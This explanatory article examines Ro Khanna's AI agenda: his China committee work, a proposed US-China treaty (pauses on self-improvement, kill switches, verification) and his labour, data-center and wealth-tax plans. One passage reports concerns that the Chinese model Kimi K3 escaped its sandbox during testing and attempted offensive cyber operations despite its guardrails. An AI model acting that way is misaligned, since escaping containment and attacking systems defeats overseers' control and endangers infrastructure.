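Khanna joined the leadership of the China committee with a reputation as a moderate on China. He had voted against forcing the sale of TikTok, and in 2025 he took part in the first House delegation to visit China since 2019. In *Democrats Have a Chance to Offer a Smarter China Policy*, Blade-Smith (2026) hoped Khanna would rein in the committee, which had pressured American universities to end exchanges with Chinese partners. According to TBPN Digest, Khanna pointed out after the trip that a third of the world's AI talent is based in China and argued that keeping out Chinese students and entrepreneurs would be self-defeating.

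He has been more hawkish on AI itself. At a hearing on April 16, 2026, he asked whether "distillation", training a model on the answers of a better one, was the most serious way for China to acquire advanced AI illicitly. The witnesses agreed that it mattered but also raised other routes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution put access to computing power near the top as well. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, cited access to leading American chips. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute warned that the United States could not protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, if China decided to steal them.

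Khanna used the rest of his time to argue that safety rules help national security. He asked whether the Commerce Department's AI testing office, CAISI, should be "beefed up". Mahmood, from a think tank close to Trump, suggested funding it at $50 million to $100 million a year, according to *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses* (2026), from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP.

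By August CAISI had no permanent director. Khanna wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on August 13 to ask why the White House had reportedly ousted two CAISI leaders, Collin Burns and Chris Falls, and why CAISI had been unable to publish some assessments. He also asked about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. American and British government testers had found that the model's guardrails did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and security experts were worried that it had escaped its sandbox during a test.

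Much of the letter was about propaganda, though. Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on how Chinese models manipulate content and asked whether it would test future models for Communist Party talking points, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). Six weeks before he spoke of extinction, disinformation was still one of his main concerns about AI, as it had been in 2024.

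### The campaign for a treaty

Khanna timed his push for an agreement with Beijing to Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on September 24, 2026. He asked the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot to join American labs in a commitment to "pace the frontier", or slow development until safeguards catch up. He gave them until September 22, and none replied. In a speech in New York on September 21, he laid out a China strategy that included joint safeguards against losing control of AI.

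Two days later he held a virtual shadow hearing on a binding and verifiable agreement. The same day, all eleven Democrats on the committee urged Trump to make AI a central topic with Xi, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats. Khanna also wrote to Secretary of State Rubio that month. In the Senate, seventeen Democrats asked Trump to seek common testing rules and consider a mutual pause, IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported.

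On September 29 Khanna tried the Chinese companies again with more detailed questions. He asked whether they were building self-improving systems, when they expected to reach AGI, whether they had kill switches, how they tested models before release and whether they would allow independent inspections. "Neither the US nor China wins if humans lose control of this technology," he wrote, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026).

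The same letters accused the companies of involvement in human rights abuses, censorship and the illicit copying of American models. The accusations may be justified, but they were unlikely to produce a friendly answer. Silence could still help Khanna's argument, since he told the companies that each refusal would "only strengthen the case" for a treaty between governments.

In a separate letter, Khanna asked Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, for formal assessments of how well the United States could respond if it lost control of an advanced AI system, and of how well Xi and the Communist Party understand catastrophic AI risks. The second assessment matters for a treaty because Beijing is more likely to keep an agreement if it fears the same disaster.

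Khanna's treaty would rest on five principles, which he repeated at another shadow hearing on December 3:

- a global pause on recursive self-improvement
- a global pause on AGI
- mandatory kill switches
- mandatory auditing
- "robust verification to ensure Beijing plays by these rules"

In *US and China can't afford an AI arms race*, an opinion article for Fox News, Khanna (2026) proposes a pause on superintelligence instead of AGI. He probably means the same thing by both, because he defines AGI as "AI that exceeds human capabilities". That definition is too loose for a treaty, because computers already exceed human capabilities at many tasks. Negotiators would have to agree on which capabilities count and who would test for them.

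At the December hearing Khanna admitted that "a comprehensive treaty will not happen tomorrow" with Trump in the White House. He suggested areas where the two governments could act sooner, and first appealed to them to "save the Internet". He said American models generally have better protections against use in cyberattacks, while anyone can download China's models, which have far fewer constraints. He wanted Beijing to regulate them, arguing that a crash of critical infrastructure would hurt China as much as the United States, according to IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026).

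Khanna pointed to the recent run of website failures as a warning. The Associated Press had reported in November that the government and the affected companies saw no evidence that a cyberattack caused that month's major outages. The AP did find an indirect link to AI, because organizations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had discovered, and hasty patches can break things. The outages therefore support Khanna's point about how fast AI finds bugs better than his point about Chinese models.

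### Could it work?

Verification is the hardest problem. Inspectors can count missiles, but a self-improvement experiment is software running in a data center that may look like any other. Khanna has proposed that leading American and Chinese scientists develop ways to check compliance in joint technical working groups, and he wants US intelligence agencies to get better at monitoring Chinese labs. These are sensible places to start, but in proposing them he tacitly admits that the tools for "robust verification" don't exist yet.

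Developers also can't use a kill switch on copies of a model that people have downloaded and run on their own machines. Many of the Chinese models that worry Khanna can be downloaded this way. In 2024 he and his colleagues defended open-source developers by arguing that it was unreasonable to expect them to "completely control what end users do with their products". A treaty that mandated kill switches would have to restrict the release of downloadable models or leave a very large gap in its coverage.

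Khanna shares the fear of handing China the lead in AI, which Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) discusses. "Losing the AI race to China is an economic and national security nightmare," he said on December 3. He warned that Chinese surveillance would become the global norm, and that the United States could not regulate or tax AI if the best models were Chinese. But he thought winning carelessly would also be dangerous, since non-state actors could use AI to develop biological weapons and millions of people could lose their livelihoods. He calls his alternative "competing with common sense".

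This is a good defense of the treaty, which would slow both countries, but it works less well for the Human Control Over AI Act. As Khanna has described it, the Act would ban self-improvement in the United States whether or not China adopted a similar ban. His letter to Lutnick cited experts who think China is only three to six months behind, so the United States could lose its lead if the ban lasted much longer than that. Export controls might slow Chinese labs in the meantime, though nobody can be sure by how much. Khanna could largely fix this by making the length of the ban depend on what China does, but that would make the ban a weaker safeguard if he is right that self-improving AI is an extinction risk whoever builds it.

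Neither government has shown much willingness to accept his terms. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported before the September summit that each country saw the other as the problem. The summit produced an AI dialogue and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios, but analysts told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that competition still overshadowed the shared risk. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had advised against expecting a treaty from the September talks but wanted the two sides to begin discussing how to moderate the pace of development. That is a more realistic first goal than Khanna's five principles, and his proposed working groups would be well suited to those discussions.

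## What does he want AI companies and their owners to do for workers?

Khanna wants the government to tax AI, make large companies bargain with their workers over it, and keep people in some jobs that machines could do alone. He also wants billionaires to pay a yearly tax on their wealth. None of this is law. Congress has passed neither his wealth tax bill nor his resolution on data centers. In November 2026, California's voters rejected a state wealth tax over which he had already lost many of his allies in Silicon Valley.

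### The argument

Khanna starts with the towns that lost their factories. In *Beyond The Epstein Class* (2026), a speech at the National Press Club on April 14, he said owners had made fortunes from offshoring jobs and automating plants while whole regions fell behind. He said politicians ignored scholars who warned about job losses, first in Black inner-city neighborhoods and later in white working-class towns. Now professionals are worried too. When he asked students at Brown University whether they feared not finding a job, 80 percent raised their hands.

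He expects AI to widen the gap between owners and workers. It "creates a capital biased world, with exaggerated returns to shareholders", because income that used to go to wages goes to the software's owners. He therefore thinks a living wage is not enough and wants workers to share in profits through stock or defined benefits.

Khanna's *AI for the People* (2026), an essay in The Nation, argues that the public deserves a share because taxpayers and philanthropists paid for much of the early research. His examples include ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled pictures that helped launch modern image recognition, and the Stanford library project that helped lead to Google. This is a fair argument for some public return, but it doesn't establish how much, and the companies already pay ordinary taxes on their profits.

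In the essay he calls himself an "AI democratist" rather than an "accelerationist", who wants AI developed as fast as possible, or a "doomer", who expects catastrophe. He means that voters, not a few billionaires, should decide what AI is for and who gains from it. The label has fit him less well since September, when he began warning of extinction. But he already wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, as the government regulates nuclear energy or aviation, before he proposed his licensing plan.

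### How many jobs has AI taken so far?

Not many US workers have lost their jobs to AI yet, as far as anyone can count. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country with roughly 160 million jobs.

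The count could be too high or too low. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count misses companies that stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off. Youth unemployment is a partial check on whether graduate hiring has slowed. It was 7.6% in April 2026, down from a peak of 9.2% the year before, according to Angelo's *Ro Khanna blames 'clueless' boomers for Gen Z booing AI* (2026). Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, more than all the layoffs in its count, though those jobs end when construction is finished.

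Khanna relies more on forecasts, such as the warning by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He saw more mixed evidence on a tour of western Pennsylvania. At a steel plant in Leetsdale, workers said a new robotic arm had helped rather than replaced them, according to Geanous's *In steel country, Silicon Valley's Ro Khanna pitches AI safeguards*. At another plant, robots had taken over loading the furnace, and a manager complained that he couldn't find enough electricians and mechanics.

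The low numbers don't prove Khanna wrong, since his complaint about the factory towns is that politicians waited until the damage was done. But the numbers do give a reason to prefer programs that start small and grow if unemployment rises.

### The seven principles

Khanna announced seven principles for AI at Stanford on February 20, 2026, alongside Bernie Sanders, and took the same agenda to Suffolk University's graduates in May. One principle concerns social media and another concerns safety. The other five are about workers and the places that host data centers. Most remain ideas without a price:

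| Proposal | How it would work | Cost or revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | Self-driving trucks would keep a person in charge | None given | Proposal |
| Bargaining | Large companies would negotiate with workers over new roles, profit sharing and shorter weeks | None given | Proposal |
| Token tax | Businesses that replace workers would pay tax on the AI they use | No rate given | Proposal |
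| Data dividend | Every American would get a yearly check for the data they generate | No amount given | Proposal |
| Future Workforce Administration | The government would hire people for public service | 1 million jobs; no price given | Proposal |
| Trade schools and tech institutes | The government would set up 1,000 of them | None given | Proposal |
| Data Center Bill of Rights | Communities could block or set terms for data centers | None given | Nonbinding House resolution, introduced August 2026 |
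| Federal billionaire tax | 5% of net worth every year | $4.4 trillion over ten years | Bill, introduced March 2026 |

The Future Workforce Administration, which he also calls Work for America, copies the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s. Young people leaving high school or college would spend a few years on work such as cleaning up toxic sites, tutoring, caring for the elderly or helping with federal research projects. If each job cost $60,000 in pay and benefits, a million of them would cost $60 billion a year.

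A million jobs would also be too few to keep his promise. He told the Press Club that "every young person" would have the chance to take part, but about four million Americans turn 18 each year. His 2018 jobs bill was similarly limited, offering a full guarantee only in selected cities and jobs of up to 18 months elsewhere. "You can't pilot a right," the economist Stephanie Kelton told The Intercept (2018).

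He wants a token tax partly to pay for the program and partly to discourage companies from replacing people. Tokens are the small chunks of text that AI models process, and AI companies often charge by the token. Employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on software, so the tax code does favor machines to some extent. Khanna cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who puts the tax on labor at up to 30% and the tax on digital tools at 5% or less. (In Khanna's earlier version for Fox News, the second figure was "about zero".)

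Deciding which businesses "displace labor" is difficult. A law firm that uses AI could hire two fewer graduates next year without firing anyone, and attribute the change to slow business. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced on August 7, mostly avoids this problem by taxing large AI companies on their sales. The rate would rise with unemployment, and the money would pay for a jobs agency much like Khanna's, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). This design is better, although it would also tax AI that helps people do their jobs.

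Some technology executives also like the idea. Fortune (2026) reported that Bill Gates has called for taxing tokens and robots, Amodei has suggested a 3% tax, and the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo said the company would pay 10%.

Khanna's rule for trucks is harder to defend. He says human drivers should stay even as self-driving trucks become safer and more efficient, "just as pilots must still fly our planes". But passengers want a pilot because they think having one makes the flight safer. If a truck eventually drives more safely without a driver, the driver is there to protect a job, and everyone who buys the goods it carries pays for that. A slow phase-in with help for drivers would cost less and still avoid putting millions out of work at once.

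### Data centers

A bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban building new data centers and expanding existing ones until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, according to the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

In April, Khanna said he did not support the moratorium. Broadband Breakfast's *Silicon Valley Progressive Democrat Calls for 'New Social Contract' for AI* (2026) reported that he wanted a bargain in which the companies pay for their electricity, avoid excessive water use and invest in local infrastructure. "We are going to need data centers," he told Angelo in May. This fits the rest of his program, since he hopes AI will help cure diseases and wants to tax its earnings. Supporters of the moratorium, by contrast, want to use construction as leverage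 to make Congress regulate AI.

On August 6 he introduced the Data Center Bill of Rights (H. Res. 1471). It lists ten rights for affected communities, including the right to reject any project, to see an independent impact report first and to face no increase in household electricity rates. Communities could also ban data centers within 2,500 feet of homes, schools, childcare facilities, hospitals and nursing homes. That distance is nearly half a mile, so the ban around a single house could cover about 450 acres.

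But Khanna's text only expresses "the sense of the House" that Congress should enact these rights, so it would not require developers to do anything even if the House adopted it.

Khanna complains that communities get too little in return for hosting data centers. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that fracking companies at least offered royalty checks, and he points out in his resolution that even the largest data centers often employ fewer than 150 permanent workers. Defenders reply that the projects bring tax revenue and construction jobs.

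The resolution also moved Khanna closer to Sanders, because one of its ten rights is the right to adopt statewide pauses. Later that month he backed pauses in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) called this a shift. All three are swing states, and a Fox News poll had found that 70% of voters opposed an AI data center in their community, so Khanna, a possible presidential candidate, had an obvious reason to change his position.

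The national moratorium has since gained some influential supporters. Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, called for it again on November 17, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

### Two billionaire taxes

Khanna has supported two 5% wealth taxes on people worth more than $1 billion. One, Proposition 40, a California ballot measure sponsored by a health care workers' union, would have been a one-time tax on those living in the state on January 1, 2026. Taxpayers could have spread the payments over five years, with interest. Ninety percent of the money would have gone to health care, mainly to make up for federal cuts.

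The federal version, the Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act, would tax billionaires' wealth at 5% every year. Khanna and Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced it on March 2, 2026, according to *Sanders and Khanna Introduce Legislation to Tax Billionaire Wealth*, from Sanders' office. It would apply to 938 people with $8.2 trillion between them.

The bill's summary puts the fortune of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, at $257 billion. As a California resident, he would have owed the state about $13 billion once. Under the federal bill, he would owe 5% of his fortune every year, starting with about $13 billion in the first year. After ten years, his fortune would fall to about $154 billion if his investments earned nothing, or stay the same size if they grew by a little over 5% a year.

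Sanders and Khanna's summary, *The Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act*, also lists what the tax would pay for, including a one-time $3,000 payment to each person in households making $150,000 or less, a reversal of health care cuts, and cheaper childcare. The items add up to almost exactly the $4.4 trillion the tax is supposed to raise, and a federal jobs program isn't one of them. Khanna told Geanous that the tax could also pay for free public college, but that isn't on the list either. He would need the token tax, or the defense cuts he also proposes, to pay for the jobs program and free college.

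On November 3, California voters rejected Proposition 40, with 52% opposed, and narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets and which only another ballot measure can undo. The opposing committee raised more than $333 million, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reported that Khanna said that night, "This election is just the beginning," and that the union plans to try again in 2028.

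Money doesn't fully explain the result, because Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the measure too, and the same voters extended a tax on high incomes. Proposition 42 doesn't affect the federal bill, but Trump could veto the bill, and it would probably face a constitutional challenge, since the Supreme Court has never settled whether Congress can tax wealth this way.

### The revolt in Silicon Valley

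Some of Khanna's former donors in tech broke with him in the last days of December 2025. After The New York Times reported that Page and the investor Peter Thiel might leave California over the tax, Khanna borrowed a line from Franklin Roosevelt: "I will miss them very much." Martin Casado, a venture capitalist who had given to Khanna's 2024 campaign, wrote that Khanna had alienated "every moderate I know who has supported him". Common Dreams reported that Garry Tan, another former donor, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, replied, "Time to primary him."

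Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called Khanna's support for the tax "commie" and accused him of acting out of political ambition. Khosla compared the state to a junkie who wants "a one-time shot" and will be back for another, according to Lichtenberg's *Silicon Valley legend Vinod Khosla has 'no plans to leave California'* (2026).

Ethan Agarwal, a technology entrepreneur and fellow Democrat, challenged Khanna in the nonpartisan June primary, in which the top two candidates advance. Agarwal was counting on support from Tan, whose spokesman confirmed a donation, and from the investor Chamath Palihapitiya. Bloomberg Government's *Billionaire Tax Backlash Fuels Primary Challenge to Khanna* (2026) reported that Khanna had nearly $15.5 million in the bank. Agarwal complained to The Washington Times (2026) that Khanna was visiting Iowa, New Hampshire and Nevada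 instead of fixing problems at home. A week after the vote, with ballots still being counted, Khanna had 62.3% and Agarwal 6.5%, according to the California Secretary of State's *U.S. House of Representatives District 17* (2026).

The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Khanna said the "tech lords" had spent $1 million on false attacks. That figure looks somewhat high. Citation Needed, which tracks political money from the cryptocurrency and AI industries, shows that Agarwal raised $676,000, and that outside spending came to $37,500 for him and $37,500 against Khanna. The industries' political action committees spent nothing on the race. Khanna raised $12.6 million, including $188,000 from industry donors, according to the tracker.

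Tan alleges in *Ro Khanna's 96% Problem* that 96% of Khanna's campaign money comes from outside his district. Tan is a committed opponent, so the figure needs checking against the filings. If it is right, it helps explain how Khanna could risk offending his local donors.

### Would the rich leave, and would startups suffer?

Tan's website, Garry's List, cites private polling that 80–90% of the affected billionaires had left California or planned to. By August, six had ended their residency ahead of the January 1 deadline, according to Hong's *'Only idiot startup founders stay in Cali'* (2026). Six is a small share of the 200 or more affected, but California relies heavily on income tax from the rich, so a few departures on the scale of Page's could cost the state a lot of revenue. Khosla's point about repeat taxes also applies, because a founder who expects another one has a reason to leave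 even after paying the first.

Khanna replies that founders come to Silicon Valley for its talent, and that the idea they would give up making billions over "a 1-2% tax" defies common sense. That is a reasonable defense of Proposition 40, which worked out to 1% a year for five years, but a poor one of his federal bill, which would take 5% every year. The federal tax would be harder to escape, though, because moving to Texas wouldn't avoid it and the United States taxes its citizens even when they live abroad.

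The best objection to the tax concerns founders who are rich only on paper. Mark Cuban, a billionaire investor who campaigned for Kamala Harris, pointed out that a startup's valuation can make its founder a billionaire overnight without providing any cash to pay the tax. Khanna suggested that the state lend such founders the money against their shares. If they couldn't repay after perhaps ten years, the state would keep the shares, and if the company failed, they would owe nothing. "Ro, that's insane," Cuban wrote. Khanna answered that 72% of billionaires' wealth is in public stock, which is much easier to sell. He is probably right that the problem affects a minority, but these founders are the people he most needs to keep if he wants the region to go on producing new companies.

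Khosla accepts much of Khanna's premise. He expects AI to shift income from labor to capital, and would respond by taxing capital gains like wages and using the money to abolish income tax for people making less than $100,000. Investors would owe the tax when they sell, so founders wouldn't have to find cash to pay tax on unsold shares. But the very rich can avoid selling by borrowing against their stock. Dave Friedberg, a technology investor who called the California tax a government "seizure of private property", would tax those loans. So would Khanna, though he told Axios (*The political peril of California's billionaire tax*, 2026) that he didn't think taxing them would raise as much as the wealth tax.
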